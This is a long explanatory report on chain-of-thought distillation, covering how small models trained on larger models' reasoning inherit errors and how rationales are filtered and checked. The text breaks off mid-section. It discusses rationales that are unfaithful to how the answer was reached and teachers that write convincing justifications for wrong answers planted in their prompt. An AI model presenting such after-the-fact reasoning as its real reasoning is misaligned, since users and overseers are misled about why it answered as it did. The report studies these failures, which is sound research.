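# Small models trained on larger models' reasoning: inherited errors, and the risks of relying on or displaying that reasoning

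## How a small model learns from a larger model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a small language model (the student) on step-by-step explanations written by a larger one (the teacher). Each explanation, also called a rationale, "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace", ends in an answer, and the student learns to produce both. Developers use the method mostly to cut costs. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that running a single model of 175 billion parameters takes at least 350 gigabytes of memory, on specialised hardware that most product teams can't afford.

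A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model is first trained on a huge amount of general text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on examples of the task the developer cares about. In this report, distillation means fine-tuning on examples that another model wrote.

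Training on a larger model's reasoning can make a small model far better at answering questions. The small model can also learn the larger model's mistakes, or make new ones in the same confident style.

### The recipe

The developer gives the teacher each question *q* from a dataset, often with a few worked examples, and the teacher writes a rationale *r* followed by an answer *a*. Because the teacher picks its tokens partly at random, it can write many different rationales for the same question. If the dataset records a correct answer (the gold answer), the developer can apply an answer filter, which keeps a rationale only when it ends in the gold answer. The student then trains on what remains.

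Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, state the training goal in its usual form. The student's parameters change so as to make this sum, the loss, as small as possible over all the kept examples:

loss = − Σ log P(r, a | q)

P(r, a | q) is the probability the student gives to exactly the teacher's text, given the question. When that probability is close to 1 its logarithm is close to 0, and the example adds almost nothing to the loss. When it is tiny, the example adds a lot. Since the model writes from left to right, each example's share splits into two parts:

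− log P(r, a | q) = − log P(r | q) − log P(a | q, r)

The first part of the loss covers the rationale and the second covers the answer given the rationale, and each is a sum over single tokens. Both parts measure how closely the student's text matches the teacher's, not whether it is true, so a false sentence that precedes the right answer counts as much as a true one. The answer makes up perhaps one token in thirty, so training mostly teaches the student to reproduce the wording of the rationale.

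A student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which gives it more information than a single sampled text. Kajitsuka and colleagues explain that most work on rationales doesn't do this because companies often keep those probabilities private and different model families split text into tokens differently. A developer may not need to run a teacher at all. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) names four collections of machine-written reasoning (Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts) that others have used to train models. Downloading one is convenient, but the developer has to accept someone else's choice of teacher and filter.

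### One question, in training and in use

*Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) includes a multiple-choice question about what magnets may attract: (a) clay pots, (b) roofing nails, (c) paper plates or (d) plastic cutlery. The teacher model's output is two short sentences, one saying that magnets attract metal objects and the other that roofing nails are metal objects, followed by "So the answer is: (b)".

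In training, the student processes a question together with the teacher's reasoning. At each position, training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's next token more probable. In use, the student receives only the question and writes its own reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so an early mistake remains in that text. The student never continues from its own writing in training, where the preceding reasoning is always the teacher's.

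Before distillation, the small model in this study classified all four objects as magnetic and chose the cutlery. After distillation, it wrote that magnets may attract some metals, "but not to clay pots, roofing nails, paper plates or plastic cutlery", and then chose (b), the roofing nails. This answer is correct, and the text reads like a careful elimination, but it rules out the option the model chose. The response would still get full marks on a test that compares only final answers.

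### Whether a rationale exists when the student decides

In the magnet example, as in the formula, the rationale comes before the answer. It is therefore part of the text from which the student computes its answer, and it can influence the choice. But that text also includes the question, and the student may compute the answer from the question alone.

A developer can also put the answer before the rationale in each training example. The loss for one example then splits as − log P(a | q) − log P(r | q, a), where q is the question, a the answer and r the rationale. The student learns to generate the answer first and then a rationale for it. Whatever this order does to accuracy, even a sensible rationale can't have produced the answer, because the student writes it afterwards.

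Hsieh and colleagues proposed a third arrangement, in which writing the rationale is a separate training task. The student learns to give the answer when a question has the prefix [label] and the reasoning when it has the prefix [rationale]. The total loss is the answer loss plus λ times the rationale loss, where λ is a weight. In use, the operator sends only the [label] prefix and gets an answer without reasoning, so any benefit from the rationales comes from their effect on the student's parameters during training. If the operator also wants an explanation, the student writes it in a second run that doesn't include the first run's answer, so the explanation and the answer may disagree.

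In their experiments, students given the separate task scored higher on all four datasets than students trained to write the rationale and then the answer. The teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and the student for this comparison was a version of T5 with 220 million. The gap was largest on ANLI, a hard test of whether one passage follows from another. The separate-task student scored 49.58%, while the rationale-first student scored 43.50%, slightly below the 43.58% of a student trained on answers alone. On the other three datasets, the gap between the two designs was 0.6 to 2.5 points. A T5 with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on ANLI using 80% of the training data.

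These were very small models by current standards, and present reasoning models generally write their reasoning before the answer. Some can still skip the reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA whose reasoning can be switched on or off. NVIDIA trained a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), partly on examples whose reasoning was cut off at a random length while the response stayed the same. A model trained to answer from partial reasoning may not need all the reasoning it writes, so the length of the text is poor evidence of how much reasoning the answer required, even when the reasoning comes first.

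### The 2023 study of GPT-3 and OPT

The magnet question appears in a study usually abbreviated to SCoTD, which illustrates both the method's appeal and its problems. Li and colleagues used code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, as the teacher and OPT-1.3B, an open model more than a hundred times smaller, as the student. They wrote about ten example rationales by hand for each task and had the teacher produce 30 rationales for every training question. They used three multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel. QuaRel concerns everyday physical comparisons, such as which of two surfaces is rougher.

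When the experiment used gold answers, the answer filter discarded 40.4% of the rationales for CommonsenseQA, 45.0% for OpenBookQA and 34.2% for QuaRel. The teacher was often wrong, and the filter removed only rationales that ended in a wrong answer.

Distillation helped a great deal. Before it, OPT-1.3B did roughly as well as random guessing or worse. Afterwards it beat a student trained on gold answers without rationales on all three datasets:

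| Dataset | Answers only | With 30 rationales per question | Teacher, best prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 63.0% | 67.0% | 82.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 60.2% | 67.0% | 86.4% |
| QuaRel | 59.0% | 83.8% | 86.9% |

Accuracy depended on the number of rationales per question. With only one, the OpenBookQA student reached just 50.0%, well below the student trained without rationales. Increasing the number from 30 to 50 brought almost no further gain.

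Li and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of rationales, with the final answers removed, and choose the one that was more coherent, more fluent and more likely to lead to a correct answer. The workers preferred the distilled student to the undistilled one in 59% of 900 comparisons, and in 61% of the 654 where both models had answered correctly. So the training had improved the writing, in readers' judgment. They preferred the distilled student to a GPT-3 model in 47% of 900 comparisons, and in 51% of the 659 where both had answered correctly. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split, although the GPT-3 model was usually more accurate.

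The comparison supports only a narrow conclusion, that readers' impressions were a poor guide to which model was more accurate. That is still a problem for anyone who plans to show rationales to people. The larger model was text-davinci-002, a model related to the one that had written the training rationales. The test for a difference used a strict threshold of 1%. If the 900 comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as 47% about 7% of the time, so a mild preference for the larger model remains quite possible. The workers were also not asked to check each statement for truth.

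Li and colleagues warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, and advised caution in displaying rationales to users. They wrote that a coherent rationale does not guarantee that the answer came from the process it describes, even when the answer is right. They had also seen many rationales that looked promising until the student gave a wrong answer in the last few tokens. They did not test whether rationales mislead users.

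### The practice since then

Distillation has gone from a research technique in 2023 to a routine practice. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team all treat it in their technical reports as the standard way to make the smaller models in a family.

The best-known case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large reasoning model and six student models, built on open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the students on about 800,000 examples and gave them no further training. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems. For each problem, DeepSeek sampled several responses from a partly trained version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

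On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, the smallest student scored 28.9% on a single attempt and the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. R1 scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, a much larger model without this kind of reasoning, scored 9.3%. The gain was uneven, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the smallest student scored 33.8%, well short of GPT-4o's 49.9%.

The rationales have also become much longer. SCoTD's were a sentence or two, whereas DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens each. A person can check the magnet rationale in a few seconds, but nobody is going to check all 395,000 of the mathematics examples.

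Among the open models of 2026, Falcon-H1R follows the 2023 recipe most closely. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (*Falcon-H1R*, 2026) fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on 3.1 million examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. They attribute most of its gain in reasoning to the fine-tuning. They kept only correct solutions, except for some very hard problems and theorems that are difficult to verify, so part of the data had wrong or unchecked conclusions by design.

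Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model from NVIDIA, is fine-tuned partly on reasoning from several outside teachers, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. In a later stage, the student writes its own responses and more than ten specialised teachers score them token by token. This narrows the gap between training and use, because the student now gets feedback on continuations of its own words.

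Training on a larger model's reasoning does not guarantee an improvement. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 students, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the same models before distillation, and most of the distilled versions did worse on five mathematics benchmarks. They then picked 15 other tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average, and distillation usually helped on those. They did not establish what caused the losses. Every comparison should include the student before distillation, which earlier studies of how to choose a teacher had left out.

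### Four faults and two origins

A distilled student can go wrong in several ways, and a check designed for one of them may miss the rest.

The easiest error to count is a wrong final answer. A false step is an untrue statement inside the rationale, whether or not the final answer is correct. The magnet rationale contains a false step, because magnets do attract roofing nails, but its final answer is correct.

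A rationale is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what determined the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a student might choose (b) because (b) was the most common correct letter in its training data, then write an accurate account of iron and magnetism. A rationale can also be faithful but false, as when a student picks the clay pots because its parameters encode the false belief that clay is magnetic, and writes exactly that. Reading a rationale is rarely enough to tell whether it is faithful. The magnet text looks suspicious because it contradicts the answer that follows, but to find out what decided the answer, someone would have to change the rationale or the question and see whether the answer changes.

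The remaining fault is a bias or habit inherited from the teacher, which may not be visible in any single output. Hsieh and colleagues note in their ethics statement that their students are subject to biases inherited from the teacher. Students can also inherit habits of style. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other on reasoning written by GPT-OSS-120B. Steps that propose something new to try made up 33.3% of R1's reasoning and 22.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The copy trained on R1's reasoning was also more exploratory, and was 12% more likely than the other copy to follow one proposal with another. That isn't an error in itself, though a reader may well take it for open-mindedness. Some of R1's manner was an editorial choice, because DeepSeek had annotators rewrite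 early examples of its reasoning in a natural, conversational style before training on them.

A student's false steps and wrong answers can be inherited from the teacher or its rationales, or they can be new, meaning that the student writes a false statement that the teacher's rationales did not contain. Training can be expected to produce new errors, because the phrasing of an argument is much easier to copy than the knowledge behind it. On another question in the SCoTD paper, about a word for a great many bees, GPT-3 wrote that "swarm" was the only option that fit. OPT-1.3B, which had not yet been distilled and had only a few example rationales to imitate, wrote a sentence with nearly the same structure but chose "soft drink".

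Inherited errors and errors the student makes on its own need different fixes. An inherited error can, at least in principle, be found in the training data, and it tends to recur because the same teacher wrote thousands of examples. The developer can remove the bad rationales or change the teacher. Cleaning the data won't remove the student's own errors, so the developer has to read what the student writes, and then perhaps use a larger student or a narrower task, or stop showing the rationale. The two kinds of error look alike in the student's output. The student's claim about roofing nails may have been inherited, even though it seems new beside the one teacher rationale printed with it, because the teacher wrote 30 rationales for each training question and the filter would have passed a false one that ended in the right letter.

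## Obtaining rationales from the teacher and choosing which to keep

Before training, a developer has to choose a teacher, how many rationales to collect for each question, and whether to show the teacher the gold answer. The developer also has to decide what to do about questions the teacher can't answer and rationales that are bad. Nearly all the research on these choices measures the student's test accuracy, so it is a good guide to getting right answers but a much weaker guide to getting true reasoning.

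### Which teacher

The most capable model available is often not the best teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers write rationales for the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each set. Qwen-3-30B-Thinking had the highest score among the teachers, 92.3%, but was not the best teacher for any student. The smallest student, Qwen-2.5-3B, reached 29.6% with rationales from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 91.1%, and 34.2% with rationales from Qwen-3-8B, which scored only 82.5%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3% and was the second-worst teacher for every student. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning from a distant model family is harder to learn. Four of their students were Qwen models, although the Llama student also did badly with GPT-OSS.

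*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project of more than 1,000 experiments, also found that QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower itself. Terse reasoning from the teacher can also hurt the student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of one teacher that were almost equally accurate, but one had learned to keep its reasoning short. A student guided by the terse version scored 56.9%, against 59.0% with the other. The student learned by reinforcement learning rather than by copying text, so the effect may differ in ordinary distillation.

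Trying every teacher is expensive, so Yang and colleagues looked for a cheaper test. For each token of a rationale, they take its surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives it) and its rank (1 if it is the student's most probable token, 2 if it is the second, and so on). The score for a rationale is

sum of ranks ÷ sum of surprisals

and lower is better. A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of about 9.5, because the student would have written it anyway. A token with probability 0.001 and rank 60 has a ratio of about 8.7, because it is foreign to the student. A token with probability 0.05 and rank 2 has a ratio of only 0.67. It is new to the student but within reach. Across the five students, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy after training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests the match more directly, by giving the student the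 first part of a correct rationale and counting how often it can finish the job.

These scores measure whether a student can learn from a rationale, and a false step in familiar wording may do well on them.

### How many rationales per question

The SCoTD students' gains levelled off at about 30 short rationales per question. More samples also help with long rationales, and Guha and colleagues recommend collecting several per question as an inexpensive way to enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold, but the returns diminish. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 30 and then 128 rationales per problem from Qwen3-32B and trained students on the correct ones. For a student with 14 billion parameters, the larger sample raised the average score on five tests from 49.3% to 50.8%, but generating it took more than four times as much compute.

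Extra samples also let the developer choose which rationale to keep. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) asked a teacher for five different corrections of each failed attempt by a student. They discarded corrections with wrong answers and kept the one whose first eight sentences after the error were assigned the highest probability by the student. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.0% on five mathematics tests when trained on corrections chosen this way, and 76.6% when trained on correct ones picked at random. For a second student, the gap was one point.

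### Whether the teacher sees the gold answer

A rationale is answer-blind if the teacher wrote it from the question alone, and answer-conditioned if the teacher was given the gold answer and asked to reach it. Answer-conditioning appeals to developers because almost every rationale then ends with the right answer. The *STaR* method (2022) used it for questions the model had failed, and some developers use it for every question. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which gives GPT-5-mini a question and its answer, asks for the reasoning steps, and tells it to begin with "Okay,". The output reads as if the model were working the problem out, although it was given the answer.

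In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how showing the teacher the answer affects training. They had Qwen3-8B write up to two rationales for each mathematics problem without seeing the answer, and up to two more after giving it the gold answer and asking for reasoning that arrives at it. From both sets, they kept only rationales that ended in the right answer, and only the 935 problems that the model had solved both ways. Then they trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with identical settings.

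On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on answer-blind rationales scored 95.1%, nearly the same as Qwen3-8B before this training (95.2%). The other copy scored 78.9%.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
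| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |
| MMLU, 2,000 questions (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |

All figures are averages over three training runs, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores. The AIME figure is based on only 60 problems, but the gap was between 26 and 29 points in every run.

The answer-conditioned rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so length might have explained why the student trained on them did worse. To check, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its counterpart and trained on those. The student scored 95.0%, which showed that the content of the answer-conditioned rationales was responsible.

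They then kept the gold answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Two more neutral instructions, "final-check" and "out-of-band", gave 93.7% and 94.3%. So most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards a known answer, and little from showing it the answer.

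Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned set by how early the gold answer appeared. In 438 of the 935 rationales, it appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning. A student trained on those alone scored 64.2%, while a student trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. To check whether the problems in the two groups caused the gap, they also trained students on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems did not explain it. Finally, they deleted the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 rationales. This removed about 1.4% of the text, and the score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

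The likely explanation is a mismatch between training and use. An answer-blind rationale is a sample from P(r | q), while an answer-conditioned one is a sample from P(r | q, a). A student trained on answer-conditioned rationales therefore learns to imitate reasoning written with the answer known, but in use it has only the question *q*. This student stated its final answer early in 48.7% of its responses, against 36.5% for its answer-blind counterpart, even though its prompt contained no answer. It also failed to produce a usable answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4%. For anyone who plans to display the reasoning, the early answers matter as much as the accuracy, because the student has learned to state a conclusion and then justify it.

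#### Measuring the risk before training

The answer-first rate is the share of rationales that state the gold answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. A developer can measure it without training a model. The candidate teacher answers a few hundred questions without seeing the gold answers, then answers them again with the gold answers and the usual instruction. In each correct rationale, the developer finds the first mention of the gold answer and divides its position by the length of the reasoning. For example, if the answer first appears at character 1,500 of 10,000, the result is 0.15. This is below 0.2, so the rationale counts as answer-first.

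For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 26.6% for answer-blind rationales and 47.4% for answer-conditioned ones. An answer-blind rationale can also mention the answer early, by coincidence or because the problem is easy, so the useful measure is the difference between the two rates, here 20.8 points. Lee and colleagues measured this difference for eight models from four families and trained each model on its own rationales. The correlation between the difference and the loss of accuracy was 0.96. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a difference of about zero and lost 1.2 points of accuracy, while Qwen3-1.7B had a difference of 26.2 points and lost 29.8. Before training one model from a new family, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points, and they observed a loss of 17.6.

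The correlation is based on only eight models, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.99. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest difference but was excluded because both trained copies broke down and scored under 5%.

#### Other students, and multiple-choice questions

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was both teacher and student. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the same rationales, the answer-conditioned version scored an average of 6.9 points lower than the answer-blind one, but the gaps in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points. Even the answer-blind version averaged 85.7%, below the 92.6% that Qwen3-1.7B had scored before this training. Rationales from two unrelated teachers of similar size lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points. The direction is consistent, but the size of the drop for a small student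 is uncertain, and none of these pairs differed in size nearly as much as DeepSeek-R1 and its students.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports a test that replaces the gold answer in the teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one and counts how often the teacher gives that wrong answer. Teachers shown the planted answer gave it four to five times as often as teachers shown no answer. Teachers shown no answer could match it only by chance, so the ratio makes the contrast look more surprising than it is. Still, a teacher that will justify a planted wrong answer will also justify a wrong answer in the dataset, and the answer filter will then keep the rationale.

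Lee and colleagues attribute the missing penalty on multiple-choice tests to the format, which asks a model to select an option rather than derive an answer. But the training rationales were all about mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the rationales for multiple-choice questions are themselves answer-conditioned. *Beyond Answers* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this. Its teachers saw the gold answer on six sets of mostly multiple-choice questions, and removing it lowered the student's accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 points. The teachers were weak, though (one scored 45.9% on a set of school science questions), so without the answer they must often have argued for a wrong option. The student also produced answers and rationales as separate tasks, which limits the harm an answer-conditioned rationale could do to the answer.

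For tasks whose answers are derived step by step, the sensible default is to have the teacher generate rationales without seeing the correct answer. This costs no more per rationale, and the rationales can still be filtered by whether they reach that answer.

### Questions the teacher can't solve

In answer-blind generation, if the teacher never reaches the right answer to a question, the answer filter discards all its rationales and the question drops out of the training data. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The teacher's ability therefore limits how difficult the training questions can be, and examples become scarce well before that limit.

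Suppose the teacher makes 30 attempts at each question. A question it solves 90% of the time contributes about 27 rationales. A question it solves 2% of the time contributes 0.6 on average, and the chance that it contributes none is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. With 128 attempts that chance falls to about 8%, but the easy question contributes about 115 rationales and the hard one two or three. The training set therefore has the fewest examples of the hard questions, where the student most needs them, and an average test score may not show the gap.

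Sampling more also has limits. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B failed about 13% of the hard problems in AIME 2025 on all 64 attempts, though this is only a handful of questions because the contest has 30 problems. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes problems that a model often fails with nearly the same wrong answer each time. More attempts at these will mostly repeat the mistake. The paper argues for using wrong attempts in training, which raises separate questions about what a student learns from them.

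#### Recovering failed questions with hints

*STaR* introduced the idea of showing the teacher the gold answer only for the questions it failed. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this, adding the rationales obtained this way to the answer-blind ones so that 45.8% of the data was answer-conditioned. The extra questions lowered the score of the student, Qwen3-8B, from 95.2% to 91.2%. The score of a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell by 1.5 points.

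Zhang and colleagues built a more careful rescue method, HEAL, and got the opposite result. HEAL starts with 30 answer-blind attempts per problem. If fewer than 15 succeed, the teacher makes 30 more with the gold answer in the prompt. If at most one succeeds, HEAL takes ten of the failed attempts and repairs them. It finds the step in the first third of each attempt where the teacher's uncertainty about its next token rises most sharply, cuts the text off just before that step, and has the teacher continue from there with the gold answer in the prompt. A repaired rationale therefore begins with the teacher's unaided work.

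A filter then looks for shortcuts. For each step *t*, HEAL computes

R = (how surprising step *t* is) ÷ (how uncertain the teacher still is about the gold answer after step *t*)

A high value means that an unexpected step has suddenly made the answer obvious, as happens when a rationale states a conclusion that its earlier steps don't support. HEAL drops the 20% of rationales with the highest peaks. Of the 9,429 examples that remained, 39% were answer-conditioned. The student trains on the unaided rationales first and on the hinted and repaired ones in later stages.

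The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 58.9% over five tests, compared with 51.1% for a baseline that used the same number of attempts but no hints. Two other students gained 2.8 and 6.1 points over the same baseline. Removing the filter lowered the main student's score on AIME 2024 from 54.0% to 42.1%. The staged training explained only part of the gain, since the average without it was still 54.7%.

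These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Qwen3-8B had almost no room to improve on MATH-500, so any large change in its score had to be a drop. HEAL's main student started from an average of 40.6%, and its gains from hard questions may have outweighed the harm from backward reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the answer-first rate, and they concede that some plausible but invalid rationales may remain. Neither study includes the decisive comparison, in which a stronger teacher solves the same hard questions without seeing the answers.

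A hint may also help for reasons unrelated to its content. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) studies finance problems that a student model has failed. A second model receives the failed attempt and the gold answer, marks the first wrong token and writes a short critique. The critique's content proved "largely dispensable", so improvement after hints is weak evidence that the hints supplied missing knowledge.

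A developer who wants to rescue questions the teacher failed could try a second teacher first. If hints are the only option, it makes sense to use the derive-first instruction, tag the rescued examples, and train one student without them for comparison.

### What an answer filter misses

As an invented example, suppose a teacher writes 10,000 rationales. Of these, 8,000 reach the right answer, but a quarter of those contain a false step. The remaining 2,000 rationales reach a wrong answer, and all are flawed.

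| | Rationales | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| After the filter | 8,000 | 2,000 | 25% |

The filter has halved the number of flawed rationales, leaving 2,000. These 2,000 all end in a correct answer, which makes their flaws harder to notice.

A quarter of long rationales could plausibly contain a false step. If 1% of steps are false and the errors are independent, a rationale with 30 steps has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Some of these errors will be false starts that the teacher later corrects, and the developer has to decide whether to count them.

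On multiple-choice tests, the filter is also weakest on the hardest questions. If a teacher either solves a four-option question properly or guesses at random, lucky guesses make up about 3% of the rationales that pass when it can solve 90% of an easy set, and about 69% when it can solve 10% of a hard set.

Test scores give developers little reason to worry about this. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none improved accuracy significantly. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people hand-picked the rationales with correct reasoning. Students trained on those did 5 to 11% worse than students trained on everything that passed the answer filter, which the paper describes as a trade-off between the quality and quantity of examples. Both findings are about the accuracy of answers, so they leave open whether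 stricter filtering makes the student's written reasoning more truthful.

### Stricter checks and what they cost

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier model reads each step | False steps of many kinds | Errors that it shares with the teacher | One or more model calls per rationale |
| Running code or checking a proof | Wrong calculations, invalid formal steps | A misreading of the question | Rewriting the task in a checkable form |
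| Retrieving sources | False or outdated facts | Bad inferences from true facts | A reliable collection of documents |
| Several teachers | Mistakes peculiar to one teacher | Mistakes common to all | Running every teacher |
| Expert review of a sample | Subtle errors, and faults in the other checks | Everything outside the sample | Expert time |

A verifier model is the most general of these checks. In the invented example, suppose a verifier catches 80% of the flawed rationales and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. That would leave 5,400 sound rationales and 400 flawed ones, cutting the flawed share from 25% to 7% but losing 600 sound rationales. There is little evidence on how well real verifiers do this. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 30 rationales from each stage of HEAL. It found serious problems in 1 of the 30 answer-blind rationales, 8 of the 30 repaired ones, and 3 of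 the 30 repaired ones that had passed the shortcut filter. With samples that small, the drop from 8 to 3 could be chance. GPT-5.4 also considered 13 of 30 rationales acceptable that the filter had rejected. Zhu and colleagues audited 50 cases in which a teacher model had to locate the first error in a student's attempt, and found that the teacher was right in 88% of them.

Some recent pipelines routinely include a judge model. *Context-CoT* (2026) collects one rationale from each of six teachers, removes malformed ones, and has a judge check both the answer and the reasoning. Other pipelines check less thoroughly. *Overtaught, Underlearned* (2026) builds lessons for questions a student has missed and checks their answers, format and arithmetic, but states that these checks "do not certify every reasoning step".

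Code and formal proofs allow a stricter test, because a program either runs correctly or doesn't, but the test covers only the part that runs. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with programming problems and kept only solutions that passed every test. The answer-conditioned rationales still lowered the student's score on a standard coding benchmark by 9.5 points, because the student learned something harmful from the text around the correct code. A step-by-step verifier might also accept such text, since a rationale can be built backwards from the answer without containing a false statement.

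Retrieval suits factual subjects such as medicine, where a rationale can reach the right answer through a false claim. None of the experiments described above tested retrieval on training rationales, so the case for it rests on common sense.

The evidence for using several teachers is modest. When Tian and colleagues replaced the weaker teacher's rationales with extra ones from the stronger teacher, the student's accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 3.3 points. They also show a science question on which the generally stronger teacher reasoned wrongly and the weaker one was right. Such disagreement is an easy way to spot questions that need a closer look, but agreement is less informative because many models learn from overlapping text.

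Experts can estimate how much of a large dataset is flawed by reviewing a random sample, although they can't review enough to remove every flawed rationale. If specialists read 200 of the 8,000 rationales at random and find 50 flawed, the true share is probably between 19% and 31%. At ten minutes each, that takes about 33 hours. The developer can also use the 200 judgments to estimate how often a verifier model is right on this material, which published figures can't establish. The sample should include more than a proportional share of questions the teacher rarely solved, because lucky guesses and hinted rationales are more common among them.

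## Training the student, and which of the teacher's faults it takes over

Some flawed rationales will get past every check and into the training set. To measure their effect, researchers alter the rationales, keep the questions and answers the same, and train one student on each version. A student trained on bad rationales can often still give right answers, but the reasoning it writes gets worse. Students also pick up some of their teacher's weaknesses even when every training rationale reaches the correct answer.

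### Moving and scrambling the rationale

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small students (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on short rationales written by Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was given each question with its gold answer. They compared putting the rationale before the answer in the training text with putting it after. On the three multiple-choice datasets that SCoTD had used, every student did better with the rationale after the answer.

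They then shuffled the words of each rationale and trained the students again. These are the scores on CommonsenseQA:

| Student | No rationale | Rationale before answer | Rationale after answer | Shuffled, before | Shuffled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.11% | 67.20% | 70.92% | 34.56% | 69.56% |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.77% | 70.83% | 72.56% | 19.37% | 72.19% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.53% | 70.61% | 72.64% | 25.80% | 71.13% |

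Shuffling lowered scores by at most 1.5 points when the rationale came after the answer, but lowered them drastically when it came before. Phi-1.5 fell to the level of random guessing, which is 20% on these five-option questions.

When the answer comes first, the rationale can help only through its effect on training, and very little of its text was necessary. Students still beat the no-rationale baseline when Wadhwa and colleagues blanked out 60% of the words at random. When the researchers kept only the few words that most influenced the answer, GPT-2 scored 71.30%, slightly more than with the full rationale. The rationale seems to have worked as a list of relevant words for these students. In the magnet question, one such word would be "metal", which connects magnets to roofing nails.

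The collapse in the other arrangement probably happens because the student learns to copy. Many of the rationales state the answer outright ("The answer is B because..."), and the letter is still there after shuffling, so the student can learn to copy it during training. In use, the student has to write the scrambled text itself, which does little to steer it towards the right letter. This resembles the mismatch that made answer-conditioned rationales so harmful.

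Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the student benefits only from the extra computation before it answers. They replaced the rationale with meaningless placeholder tokens. The placeholders helped, sometimes substantially, but never as much as a real rationale.

These findings cover only very small models, short rationales and multiple-choice questions. A small model is unlikely to answer a competition problem correctly before doing pages of working, so the advice to put the answer first doesn't extend to long reasoning.

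### Right answers with false rationales

A developer is more likely to have fluent rationales with false content than scrambled text, which is obviously defective. A teacher's free prose is hard to mark as true or false, so *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) built rationales from a template instead of having a teacher write them. Each rationale gives the question's category, then cites the facts in the accompanying text that answer it.

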